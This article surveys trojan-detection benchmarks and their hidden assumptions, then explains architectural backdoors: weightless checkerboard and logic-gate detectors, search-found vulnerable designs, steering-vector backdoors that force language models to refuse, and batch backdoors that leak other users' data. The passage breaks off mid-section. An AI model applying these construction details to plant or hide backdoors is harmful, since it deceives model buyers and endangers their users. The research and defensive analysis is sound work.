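# Backdoors that trojan detection benchmarks do not test for

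## What do trojan detection benchmarks test, and what do they assume?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in an AI model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger in advance, and it can be a pattern of pixels, a word or some other condition. Without the trigger, the model performs its ordinary task well, so a buyer who tests it on ordinary data finds nothing wrong. Backdoors are also called trojans, and the field's main competitions use that term in their names.

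The usual example of a backdoor is one in a traffic-sign classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph of a road sign and outputs one label from a fixed list. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that reads stop signs correctly unless they carry a certain sticker, in which case it reports a speed limit. To build it, an attacker adds the sticker to some of the training photographs, changes their labels to "speed limit" and mixes them in with the rest. Normal training then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) until its outputs match the labels. Because the altered photographs are all labelled "speed limit", the network learns to give that label when it sees the sticker, while also learning to read ordinary signs. This method, called data poisoning, is the most common way to plant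 a backdoor.

Backdoor attacks are measured by attack success rate and clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) poisoned a classifier of handwritten digits, using a small white square in the corner of the image as the trigger. The attack success rate was 99.9%. Clean accuracy was 98.54%, against 98.88% for the same network without the backdoor, which is too small a drop to make anyone reject the model.

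So a defender has to examine the model itself, usually without having seen any triggered inputs. There are three main families of methods for doing this.

### Trigger inversion: Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion means searching for an input change that would activate a backdoor. The best-known example, Wang and colleagues' Neural Cleanse, relies on the fact that a small change is enough to fool a backdoored classifier. Making a clean network label every photograph "speed limit" would require repainting a good part of each picture, but if the network has a backdoor leading to that label, a patch the size of the trigger sticker is enough for all of them. The smallest change that sends every input to the attacker's label is therefore no larger than the trigger, and it should be far smaller than the change needed for any other label.

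The defender does not know which label the attacker chose, so Neural Cleanse tries each in turn. For a candidate label t it looks for a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the photograph stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern covers it completely. Using a set of clean images, an optimiser adjusts m and Δ to make this sum as small as possible:

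loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the network. The loss is large when the network does not output t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values (the L1 norm), roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The factor λ balances the patch's effectiveness against its size. Wang and colleagues varied λ during the search so that the final patch made the network label more than 99% of the clean images as t.

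For a network with ten labels, Neural Cleanse produces ten patches, and its last step is to check whether any of them is suspiciously small. It computes the median of the ten sizes and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from that median. It then divides each patch's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. If a patch is smaller than the median and scores above 2, its label is marked as infected. Suppose the sizes are 12, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 84. The median is 71 and the median absolute deviation is 6, so the patch of size 12 scores 59 divided by 8.9, or about 6.6, while the others all score below 1.5.

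On six backdoored image classifiers the smallest patch always scored above 3, and on their six clean counterparts it stayed below 2. The method also raised some false alarms about individual labels, including 23 in a face recogniser with 1,283 labels. It is slow because the search runs once per label. On one graphics card, the search takes 5.2 hours for that face recogniser and up to 17 days for the most complicated models, though Wang and colleagues found a shortcut that cut the face recogniser's time by three quarters. The recovered patch can look different from the attacker's trigger. In one model the attacker had used a large square with a mask size of 3,481, and the search found a patch of size 311, in a different part of the image, that set off the same backdoor.

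Each step assumes something about the attacker. Xu and colleagues point out that an "all-to-all" backdoor, which shifts every label to the next one along, creates a shortcut into every class, so there is no outlier to find. They also list large triggers among the cases that Neural Cleanse does not handle. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes two ways the search itself can fail. It can get stuck before it finds the patch, even for the simple kind of backdoor it was designed to catch, and it can find a near-perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned. With one set of small photographs, the supposed trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test for new attacks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new attack on pretrained image networks, runs it with the same search for each class and the same kind of outlier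 score.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis examines a network's weights and uses no inputs. If training put a backdoor into the weights, they should differ statistically from those of a clean network, and a classifier might learn the difference from enough examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, describes the usual procedure. The defender computes a list of numbers for each layer of the network, such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean, various norms, and the singular values of the weight matrix. Some versions add measures of how sharply the training loss curves around the network's weights. The defender does this for a collection of models already labelled clean or backdoored, then fits an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to the lists.

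A simpler variant feeds the weights themselves into a linear classifier. The weights need sorting first because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so two networks that compute the same thing can have their weights in different places. If the suspect model was derived from a known public one, the defender can subtract the original model's weights and look only at the changes.

Scans of this kind are quick because they don't run the network, but they work less well on large networks. A large network with an easy task has a lot of spare capacity, so the trace of a backdoor is hard to find among weights that hardly matter to the main task. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when a reference set was available, and significantly worse on large, complex models.

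### Meta-networks: MNTD

A meta-network is a classifier whose input is another network. Xu and colleagues built one called MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection). To use it, the defender only needs to submit inputs to the suspect model and read the probabilities it returns.

The defender first trains "shadow models", which do the same task as the suspect model but less well, because they learn from a much smaller dataset (in the experiments, 2% of the size of the suspect model's). Some shadow models are clean and the others have backdoors. Since the defender doesn't know what the real attacker chose, they draw each backdoor's trigger and target behaviour at random from a broad distribution. The defender then gives every shadow model the same few query inputs and trains a meta-classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones by their outputs. The queries start out random, but the training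 signal that improves the classifier also adjusts them, so they gradually become the inputs that best separate the two groups.

MNTD reached an average AUROC of 97% across image, speech, text and tabular tasks with only ten queries. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. MNTD also did well on some kinds of attack it wasn't trained on, and a partly randomised version still had an AUROC of around 90% when the attacker knew how the system worked.

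Xu and colleagues say that MNTD makes no assumptions about the attack strategy. Their threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can change and what a defender can see) lets the attacker change the data, training and weights freely, and excludes only hardware attacks. But the backdoored shadow models used to train MNTD's classifier all come from data poisoning. The classifier therefore learns how poisoned networks tend to respond, and whether that carries over to other backdoors has to be tested experimentally.

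MNTD did badly in a later experiment. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on equal numbers of clean and backdoored classifiers, with eight kinds of backdoor, so guessing would be right half the time. When the backdoors all led to a single label, MNTD classified 58.1% of the models correctly and Neural Cleanse 55.0%. On all-to-all backdoors, both fell to around 23%, too far below chance for a lack of signal alone to be a likely explanation. These figures should be read with some caution, because Mirzaei and colleagues were introducing their own detector, which scored 90.7% and 87.5%, and authors seldom tune rival methods as carefully as their own. Still, the drop from an AUROC of 97% to near-chance accuracy is large, even allowing for the different measure. Mirzaei and colleagues give the obvious explanation,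 which is that detectors trained on example models do well on known attacks but fail to generalise to new ones.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

A trojan detection benchmark is a set of models, some clean and some backdoored with planted triggers. The organisers make these models themselves, because comparing detectors takes hundreds of models known to be clean or backdoored and there is no natural supply of them. They publish some of the models for training detectors and keep others back for the test.

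In *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe the benchmark they built for a competition at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. The detection track had 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored, split equally between training, validation and test sets. The classifiers covered handwritten digits, German traffic signs and two collections of small photographs, and used three familiar types of network. Each trigger was either a random black-and-white patch somewhere in the image or a random pattern blended into the whole image, and it made the classifier give any image containing it one fixed label. According to the competition's *FAQ*, the organisers started from these two attacks because they were well known, and did not limit how much clean data a detector could use.

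They made the backdoors harder to find than the textbook versions. They fine-tuned a clean network on poisoned data, with penalties that kept the result similar to clean networks, and trained it to behave normally on triggers that were almost right. This worked against the existing detectors, with Neural Cleanse scoring an AUROC of 73.7 and MNTD 63.4.

The winning team scored 99.98 with a simple weight analysis. It concatenated summary statistics of each layer's parameters and fitted simple regression models to them, which worked well on the digits and on both photograph collections. Entrants had less success identifying the trigger. In a separate track, they had to mark the location and shape of the patch in networks they knew to be backdoored, and the best overlap with the true patch was 28.4 out of 100.

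In another track, entrants each trained 200 backdoored digit classifiers, with an attack success rate above 97%, and tried to get them past three baseline detectors. The best of those detectors had an AUROC of 94.1 against standard backdoors, and the leading entries reduced that to about 50. MNTD did no better than chance against them, even though the organisers trained it on the networks that the entrants had submitted. For the final round, the organisers used one of these evasive methods to build a set of 1,000 digit networks, half of them clean, and invited the detection teams to try again. Neural Cleanse scored 60.3 and MNTD 49.8, while two teams scored 100 and a third scored 99.7.

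Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors is little assurance of evading future ones, and that it may be difficult to plant a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the weights. Both conclusions seem right for the backdoors in the competition. The second may not hold as well elsewhere, because there is reason to think the winners relied heavily on having examples made in the same way as the test models.

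A classifier trained on weight statistics learns to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. In the challenge, the organisers made the backdoored networks by training clean networks further under special penalties. Any trace this extra training leaves in the weights will help the classifier, even if the trace has nothing to do with a trigger. The rules barred entrants from training their own backdoored networks, because the organisers did not want to favour teams with more computing power, so the winning classifiers learned about backdoored weights only from the organisers' networks.

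Matching examples are not enough on their own. MNTD failed in the evasive track because it relied on the networks' answers to a few queries, while the trace was in their parameters. But the winning methods probably did need matching examples. One of the successful teams in the final round ran a deep classifier directly on the raw parameters, and a classifier of that kind has to be trained on labelled networks, which a real attacker does not supply. Most of the winning teams also used different methods for different image collections and network types, which is reasonable in a contest but makes it harder to build a general scanner from their work.

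### TrojAI

The other large benchmark comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its test teams made 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The smallest were networks of a few layers that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters. The rest were image and text classifiers, object detectors, question-answering systems, malware detectors for phones and networks, and agents that navigate simple simulated worlds.

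The triggers were more varied than those of the 2022 challenge. Some were coloured polygons that worked only on one class of object, in one part of the picture, or in a certain colour. Others tinted the entire image like a photo filter, which undermines any method that looks for a small patch. Text triggers were words or short phrases, and the trigger for one group of agents was an arrangement of obstacles that could also arise by chance. The teams planted nearly all of these backdoors by poisoning the training data or, for the agents, by changing the reward they received when they saw the trigger.

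TrojAI's threat model is outsourcing, in which an organisation pays someone else to build a model, or downloads one, and must decide whether to trust it without having seen the data or the training. The programme therefore did little work on screening training data, and it left out backdoors built into a network's architecture on the ground that inspecting the model would reveal them.

Teams submitted detection software, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran on isolated machines against models that no team had seen. NIST also kept a further holdout set to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test through repeated submissions. The first scoring rule was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams spent much of their effort trimming their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and the programme later switched to AUROC. This made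 the contest fairer, but AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks a batch of models. A buyer checking a single model needs a threshold for deciding whether it contains a trojan, which AUROC doesn't evaluate.

Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. False alarms were a problem throughout. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes looks much like a backdoored one, and some clean networks have "natural" weak spots that respond to a patch just as a planted backdoor would. Running time also limited the older methods. In the comparison by Mirzaei and colleagues, Neural Cleanse correctly classified 75.1% of the models in the first of TrojAI's image rounds and 72.2% in the second. In the third, it took an average of more than 23,000 seconds per model, and they report no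 accuracy for that round.

TrojAI's results also support the worry about models made in the same way. Its detectors overfitted easily, sometimes to the peculiarities of a single round. When the test teams varied one factor at a time, many detectors still worked on a new architecture or source dataset but were extremely sensitive to the training settings (the learning rate, the number of passes through the data), the characteristics of the trigger and noise, all of which a real attacker can choose freely. Weight analysis was harder when the organisers trained every network from scratch, because the clean models differed widely from one another. It was easier when they fine-tuned all the models from one public original, because the weights moved very little and a defender could compare each model with its source to look for anything odd. Every language-model round used fine-tuning, because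 training such models from scratch would have cost too much.

The language-model rounds were also small. The April 2024 round had 12 models for training and 12 for testing, and the October 2024 round had 11 for training and 136 for testing. AUROC compares each backdoored model with each clean one. If half of 12 test models have a backdoor, there are 36 such pairs, and each accounts for almost three percentage points of the score. A detector that ranked the models at random would get a perfect score about once in 924 attempts, so the perfect scores that several teams achieved were not luck, but they cover only 12 models.

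Those 12 were easy because the organisers had trained the trigger and the response into the April models word for word. Given the first piece of the trigger phrase, a model would complete the rest, which a normal model would not be expected to do. For later models, the organisers changed the response from a fixed string to a change of subject, such as a correct answer that drifts into an advertisement for an invented product. In a separate experiment on the April round, researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise the backdoor at work. Their accuracy depended on where the response had appeared in training. The probes reached an average AUROC of 99.8% when it had always come straight after the trigger, but 86.5% when it had come at a random later point.

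### Backdoors that work only some of the time

TrojAI rounds included a backdoored model only if its backdoor worked reliably. The test teams excluded models whose triggers worked less often, and Reese and colleagues report how existing detectors performed on these models. An attacker might well settle for a less reliable backdoor, because it takes fewer poisoned examples and may be less conspicuous. If thousands of people use the model, a trigger that works one time in five will still work often.

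To enter a question-answering round in August 2023, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions, measured by how much its answers overlapped with the attacker's chosen answer. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers tested how well every detector submitted up to March 2024 separated these weakly backdoored models from clean ones. The median drop in AUROC from the original test was less than five points. The detectors that had done best on the original test did not lose noticeably more than the rest, which they would have if they had been fitted to strong backdoors.

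The language-model round of April 2024 gave a different result. It required an attack success rate above 95% for every trigger in a model. The researchers found 12 models that kept their general ability but fell below 95% on all their triggers. Four teams' detectors scored perfectly on the original test, but their performance on the weaker backdoors varied widely and, in the worst case, dropped to roughly random guessing.

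Twelve models are too few to support strong conclusions, and the two results do not establish a contrast between old and new kinds of network, because a "low" success rate means something different in each. A language model whose trigger worked nine times in ten would have counted as weak, while the question-answering models really were weak, and the detectors still found most of them. The success rate alone therefore does not determine whether a detector works. The language-model detectors plausibly did worse because they relied on the strong word-for-word memorisation peculiar to that round, which lighter poisoning would weaken, but the study does not test this. It does show that a detector can lose its perfect benchmark score when the backdoor differs from the tested ones in a single respect that an attacker controls.

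### The assumptions behind the scores

The 2022 challenge and TrojAI differ in scale, tasks and scoring, but they share five main assumptions about the attack.

1. The backdoor is in the weights of a standard architecture. TrojAI states this openly. In the 2022 challenge it was a condition of entry, since the organisers handed out the code that defined the network and even the teams building evasive backdoors could change only the numbers inside it.

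2. The file that the detector scans is the file that somebody later runs. The test server loads a model, the detector gives its score, and there the matter ends. People who deploy models often compile them, compress them or train them further first. Xu and colleagues allowed for one case of this kind when they included an attack that lies dormant until the user fine-tunes the model.

3. The model has outputs that a trigger can flip. Neural Cleanse goes through the labels one by one, and the attack success rate itself presupposes an answer that the attacker wants. An image network that produces only a list of numbers, for other models to build on, has no labels to go through.

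4. The trigger nearly always works. The thresholds were 97% for evasive entries in the 2022 challenge and 95% in TrojAI's language-model round, and Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that succeeds on more than 99% of images.

5. The test models come off the same production line as the training models. In TrojAI the organisers made one batch for each round and divided it into training, test and holdout sets. They loosened this somewhat towards the end, when some rounds gave the teams a single clean model and a single backdoored one to learn from, but those two still came from the batch that supplied the test.

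## How can a backdoor sit in a network's architecture?

In the 2022 challenge, the organisers fixed every network's architecture and let entrants change only the weights. Outside a competition, whoever supplies a model usually also supplies its architecture, as code that defines the network's operations and how they connect. These operations and connections make up the network's computation graph, and an attacker can put a backdoor there without changing the weights.

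In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) named this kind of backdoor and designed the first one. Their attacker can only write the network's definition. In the hardest case for the attacker, the victim discards all the supplied weights and trains the network from scratch on their own data. This is realistic because people often copy model definitions from open-source projects. Even standard designs circulate in several slightly different versions, so a small deviation need not look suspicious. An attacker who controls the compiler can add similar operations later.

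### Why retraining does not remove it

Training changes a network's weights but not its computation graph. Some operations in the graph use weights. A convolution, for example, multiplies neighbouring pixels by learned numbers and adds up the results. Other operations, such as taking a maximum, averaging a block of pixels or adding two arrays, have no weights, so they compute the same thing before and after training, even if someone resets every weight to a random value. Retraining therefore cannot alter a trigger detector that consists only of such operations.

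Retraining could still defeat the backdoor indirectly if the detector's signal were nonzero on some training images, because the layers after the point where the signal enters the network could learn to cancel it. Suppose one of these layers normally receives the values h, and the backdoor changes this to h + b. If b is zero for every training image, the layer receives exactly what it would in a clean network, so training adjusts its weights in the same way. The layer first receives a nonzero b when the attacker presents the trigger, after training is over.

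So the detector must not activate on ordinary images. It also has to take the image itself as input, rather than a later layer's output, because the attacker cannot predict what that output will represent after retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that retraining a network, even on the same data, changes the order of its convolutional filters.

### The checkerboard detector

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain their design using AlexNet, an early image classifier. Its convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of features, a pooling layer shrinks the grid to 6 by 6, and the final layers choose a label. The attacker adds a connection from the original image straight to the pooling layer and places the detector on that connection.

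An early version of the detector responded to a white patch of 3 by 3 pixels, which is too common in ordinary photographs. The improved version responds to white and black pixels close together, as in a small checkerboard. If x is a pixel's value, from −1 for black to 1 for white, the detector computes this for each 3-by-3 block:

A = mean[(e^(βx) − δ)^α] × mean[(e^(−βx) − δ)^α]

The first mean is large if the block contains white pixels, and the second is large if it contains black ones. Because the formula multiplies them, A is large only when both are present. (The paper prints the power α outside the mean. Its description of the white-patch version applies the power to each pixel first, and the example below works only in that order.)

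With β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10, the values given for the white-patch version, a white pixel contributes (e − 1)^10, or about 224, to the white mean and about 0.01 to the black mean. A black pixel does the reverse, and a mid-grey pixel contributes nothing to either.

| 3-by-3 block | White mean | Black mean | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All white | 224 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| Checkerboard (5 white, 4 black) | 125 | 100 | 12,400 |

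The checkerboard scores over 5,000 times as high as the white patch. The large power also keeps the detector's output low on moderate contrasts, since a pixel halfway between grey and white contributes only 0.013 to the white mean. But the means don't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a sharp edge with six pure white pixels next to three pure black ones scores about 11,200. The formula therefore detects extreme contrast in a small area, not checkerboards specifically.

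The network then shrinks the map of A values to the size of the pooled features and adds the two. This changes very little on most photographs. When the trigger is present, this step adds a huge number to some features, and the final layers, which were never trained on such values, give a wrong answer.

### Three tests against backdoors in the weights

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their architectural backdoor with two that change the weights: BadNets, the standard method of poisoning training data, and a "handcrafted" backdoor, in which the attacker edits the weights of a trained network. All three used a VGG-11 network and a checkerboard trigger in the bottom left corner of the image. The architectural backdoor is meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a chosen one, so they measured each network's accuracy on triggered images, where lower accuracy is better for the attacker.

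For a victim who uses the network exactly as supplied, they tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10% accuracy. Each row for a backdoor shows the best of 50 training runs, which is fair because an attacker could train many networks and release the best one. The architectural backdoor works about as well as data poisoning here and loses slightly more clean accuracy, so an attacker would have no reason to prefer it if nobody retrained the network.

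In the fine-tuning test, the attacker released a classifier trained on 19,829 images of German traffic signs, and the victim fine-tuned it on 3,158 images of Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data, and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually. The architectural backdoor still worked after 20 passes, although the wrong label it produced sometimes changed.

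In the last test, the victim reset all the weights and trained the network to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. This removed the BadNets and handcrafted backdoors, which were in the old weights. The architectural backdoor survived, and the checkerboard cut accuracy to the level of guessing, about an eighth of what it was without the trigger. In the sample photographs, the network identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith, with 100% confidence. The backdoor also did some damage without the trigger. The network's confidence on one celebrity's photograph was 37%, compared with 91% for a clean network.

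### Where the first design falls short

With the untargeted design, the attacker cannot choose or predict which wrong label the backdoor will produce. Before training, the final layers treat all the labels alike, so the architecture doesn't determine which one the disturbance will favour. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a targeted version by connecting the detector to a single output, and it produced the chosen label every time after retraining. They kept to the untargeted design because the targeted version's unusual output layer is much easier to spot.

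Clean accuracy falls because the detector also responds to ordinary images. If it does so often enough, the resulting errors can train the later layers to subtract the backdoor's signal. This happened with some of the designs that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried. They also modified a program that designs networks automatically to search for backdoored ones, but the backdoors it found were too weak to matter, and fine-tuning removed nearly all of them within a few passes through the data.

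### Detecting any pattern with logic gates

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, solved these problems by building the detector from logic gates. A logic gate takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 0 or 1 by a fixed rule. The NAND gate outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. For inputs a and b, ordinary arithmetic gives the same result:

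NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

The sign function gives 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero. If a and b are both 1, the sum is 0 and so is the output. Otherwise the sum is 1 or 2, and the output is 1. This NAND gate has no weights, because it uses only addition, subtraction and the sign function. NAND gates can be combined to compute any function of zeros and ones, which is a standard result in logic. An attacker can therefore choose any pattern, express it as a condition such as "this value is 1 and that one is 0 and the next is 1", and build a detector that outputs 1 for that pattern and exactly 0 for everything else.

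A random search over combinations of four ordinary operations found 1,067 exact versions of the gate, so a defender cannot block it by banning one sequence.

The detector outputs exactly 0 on clean images, so the backdoor has no effect on training. When Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without it from the same random starting point, the final weights were identical to the last bit. The attacker can also add the detector to a trained network. In a classifier with a clean accuracy of 92.96%, near-perfect detectors made no meaningful difference, and the worst of the deliberately imperfect ones reduced accuracy to 90.76%.

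If the two networks have identical weights, weight analysis cannot distinguish them. A meta-network such as MNTD cannot distinguish them either unless one of its queries happens to contain the trigger, because the networks produce the same outputs for all other inputs. Trigger inversion should also be difficult, because the sign function is flat on either side of its jump, so the search cannot use small changes to the input to find the direction of the trigger. These conclusions follow from the construction, and the paper does not test them by running the detectors.

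Langford and colleagues also prove that one version survives any amount of retraining. Let f(x) be the original network's output and d(x) the detector's, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The backdoored network computes:

f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x))

The network multiplies its output by 1 when the trigger is absent and by 0 when it is present, so every output for a triggered image is zero whatever the weights are. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the output, and for a triggered image such a change has no effect. A victim who unknowingly trains on triggered images will therefore not remove the backdoor. The proof relies on the multiplication being the network's last step, with no trainable layer after it.

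### Three choices and twelve types

Langford and colleagues classify architectural backdoors by three choices that the attacker makes.

- **Detection.** The detector can consist of operators alone, or it can compare the input with constants stored in the graph.
- **Propagation.** The signal can travel from the detector on a separate path around the main network, on a shared path through the network's own layers, or on an interleaved path that leaves and rejoins them several times.
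- **Integration.** The signal can force a particular answer (targeted) or just spoil the result (untargeted).

This gives two times three times two, or twelve, types. The checkerboard backdoor uses operators, a separate path and an untargeted effect.

All twelve types worked on every triggered image without reducing accuracy on clean images. Eleven of them slowed the network by 3.5% to 8%. The other, a targeted backdoor that uses operators and a shared path, made it over 100 times slower because it has to turn the network's internal representation of one object into that of another using only fixed operations. Ten of the types needed 6 to 22 extra lines of code, few enough that participants in the paper's user study usually missed the backdoors.

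In every type, the backdoor's detector must read numbers whose meaning the attacker knows without knowing the weights. The input image is the obvious source of such numbers, but the network's final outputs also work because each one stands for a known label. One of the example backdoors reads only the outputs and responds when an image has something in common with three particular classes. A backdoor therefore doesn't need the direct link from the input used in the first design, and a defender who looks only for that link will miss some backdoors.

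### Architectures found by automated search

*Neural Architectural Backdoors* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses neural architecture search instead of a handwritten detector. In this kind of search, a program tries many network designs and keeps the best, which normally means the most accurate. Pang, Li and colleagues searched for designs that are easy to fool. All 15,625 candidates consisted entirely of common operations such as convolutions, averaging and shortcuts between layers, so the chosen design has no extra branch for an inspector to find.

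It has no fixed trigger either. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce a different pattern for each image. Training a generator for every candidate architecture would take too long, so Pang and colleagues estimated how easy the training would be. They attached an untrained generator to each candidate, gave the candidate random weights and computed a matrix called the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training would change the combined output. The ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is low when training is easy. Among 900 random designs, those with low ratios tended to have high attack success rates. The search then swapped one operation at a time in its candidates and kept the changes that lowered the ratio.

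On CIFAR-10, the chosen design had an attack success rate of 81.5% and a clean accuracy of 94.3%. But ResNet18, a standard network not designed to be vulnerable, had an attack success rate of 59.7%. In both cases the attacker trained the generator against the finished network, and a generator trained that way can fool many ordinary networks. A fairer test is to keep the generator and retrain the network from scratch, as a victim would. The rates then fell to 64.6% for the chosen design and 31.2% for ResNet18. The architecture therefore does make the attack more likely to succeed, but it doesn't act as a switch like the backdoor made from logic gates. Pang and colleagues suspect that certain combinations of convolutions create shortcuts for recognising the patterns, but they have not established which ones or why.

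Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor because no single patch works on every image. The target label's outlier score stayed below 0.9 on all three image collections, short of the threshold of 2.

### Language models

The detector is simpler when the input is text. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own whole number, so the detector only has to check whether a particular number is present to find the trigger.

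In an early test on text classifiers, *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) used the detector to switch on strong random noise inside the network. BERT, an older language model fine-tuned to recognise emotions, scored 92.6% on clean text and 23.6% on triggered text. On tasks with two possible answers, accuracy on triggered text stayed between 54% and 61%, because noise can do little more than make the model guess, and guessing between two answers is right half the time.

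More recent attacks make the model behave in a specific way by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activations. To make a model refuse requests, for example, the attacker uses the difference between its average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. With the trigger, Qwen3-VL-8B refused every question in two test sets, and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98.7% in one and 99.8% in the other. Accuracy without the trigger did not change. Another vector made both models name a chosen car brand for almost any photograph of a different make.

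The refusal test used an everyday word as its trigger. In real use, such a word would soon reveal the backdoor, so an attacker would need a rarer one. Steering also had worse side effects on BLIP, a model that finds images matching a description. A vector meant to favour pictures of women raised their share of the top results from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the right image came first in only 11.7% of searches, down from 34.8%.

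These backdoors also depend somewhat more on the weights than the original design, which was notable for its independence from them. Retraining leaves the detector intact, but a steering vector is a direction in the activations of one particular trained model, and it would probably be meaningless if the victim trained the same architecture from scratch. Few people retrain a large language model from scratch, so fine-tuning is the more relevant test. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) planted a similar backdoor in the exported computation graphs of two small language models but did not try fine-tuning.

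Steering can be detected while the model is running. Activations in neighbouring layers are normally similar, but the added vector causes a sudden change from one layer to the next. Briglia and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on these similarities, using only clean inputs. It caught all 500 triggered questions to Qwen3-VL, with false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. On BLIP, it caught 92.4% and raised false alarms on 9.9%. The detector can only catch the backdoor when somebody uses the trigger, so a buyer cannot use it to check in advance whether a model is safe.

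### Backdoors that reach other users

The backdoors described so far affect the answer to the input that contains the trigger. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, describe a backdoor that affects other users' answers. Companies that run models process requests from several users together in a batch to use their hardware efficiently. Each request has its own position in the batch, and a normal model should keep the requests separate. But their data are in the same arrays, so a few added operations can copy data from one position to another.

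The attacker sends an ordinary request that contains the trigger. One version of the backdoor then delivers the victim's answer to the attacker, and another delivers the attacker's answer to the victim. Both only copy data, so they work whenever the trigger is recognised. Neither reveals the victim's prompt, because the model has already processed it when the backdoor activates. A third version uses steering to make the model repeat the victim's prompt in its answer. With the best layer, this worked on 88% to 100% of test prompts in three models with two to eight billion parameters, compared with 5% to 8% in the unmodified models. One layer gave only 7%, but an attacker can try every layer before releasing the model. The attacker cannot choose the victim, because the server decides which requests share a batch.

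Küchler and colleagues also propose a defence that can prove a model keeps its users' data separate. Their Batch Isolation Checker numbers each user in the batch. It then labels every value in the computation graph with the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends only on user 1 has the label (1, 1), and one that depends only on user 2 has (2, 2). If an operation combines them, the result takes the lower minimum and the higher maximum, which gives (1, 2). No later operation can narrow that range, so any mixing that reaches the output will show up in the output's label. If every output's label contains only its own user's number, no user's data can affect another's answer.

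They ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. It proved 361 of them safe and found leaks in 269, all accidental. To store numbers in fewer bits, these models first compute the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so each user's data slightly affects how the model rounds everyone else's. The other 1,050 files got neither result. The checker requires arrays of fixed size and a rule for every operation in the graph, conditions that many models do not meet.

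A proof applies only to the input sizes that the checker examined, so an operator has to check every size in use, because a backdoor could activate at an unchecked one. The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and it covers only interference between users. A checkerboard backdoor that spoils the answer to the attacker's own image does not mix users' data, so the checker would correctly certify that model as safe for batching.

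## Would a reviewer or a scanner notice a backdoored architecture?

TrojAI left architectural backdoors out of its benchmark because its organisers thought buyers could find them by inspection. Reese and colleagues write that most models use a well-known architecture, so a buyer can compare the network definition they receive with the published one and ask the supplier to justify any difference. They consider this check relatively straightforward and think backdoors in the weights are much harder to see.

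The argument is reasonable, but somebody has to make the comparison, and a detector that scores well on TrojAI does not make it. There may also be several published versions to compare against. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 in PyTorch's model library differs slightly from the design in the original paper, and that a popular community version differs again. An honest supplier's network may therefore not match the buyer's reference copy, and the buyer must judge whether the difference is harmless.

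### Did TrojAI test any architectural backdoors?

One source claims that TrojAI did test for architectural backdoors. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) write that TrojAI's round 15, which they date to 2024, was the first public benchmark to include models with hidden branches in their graphs.

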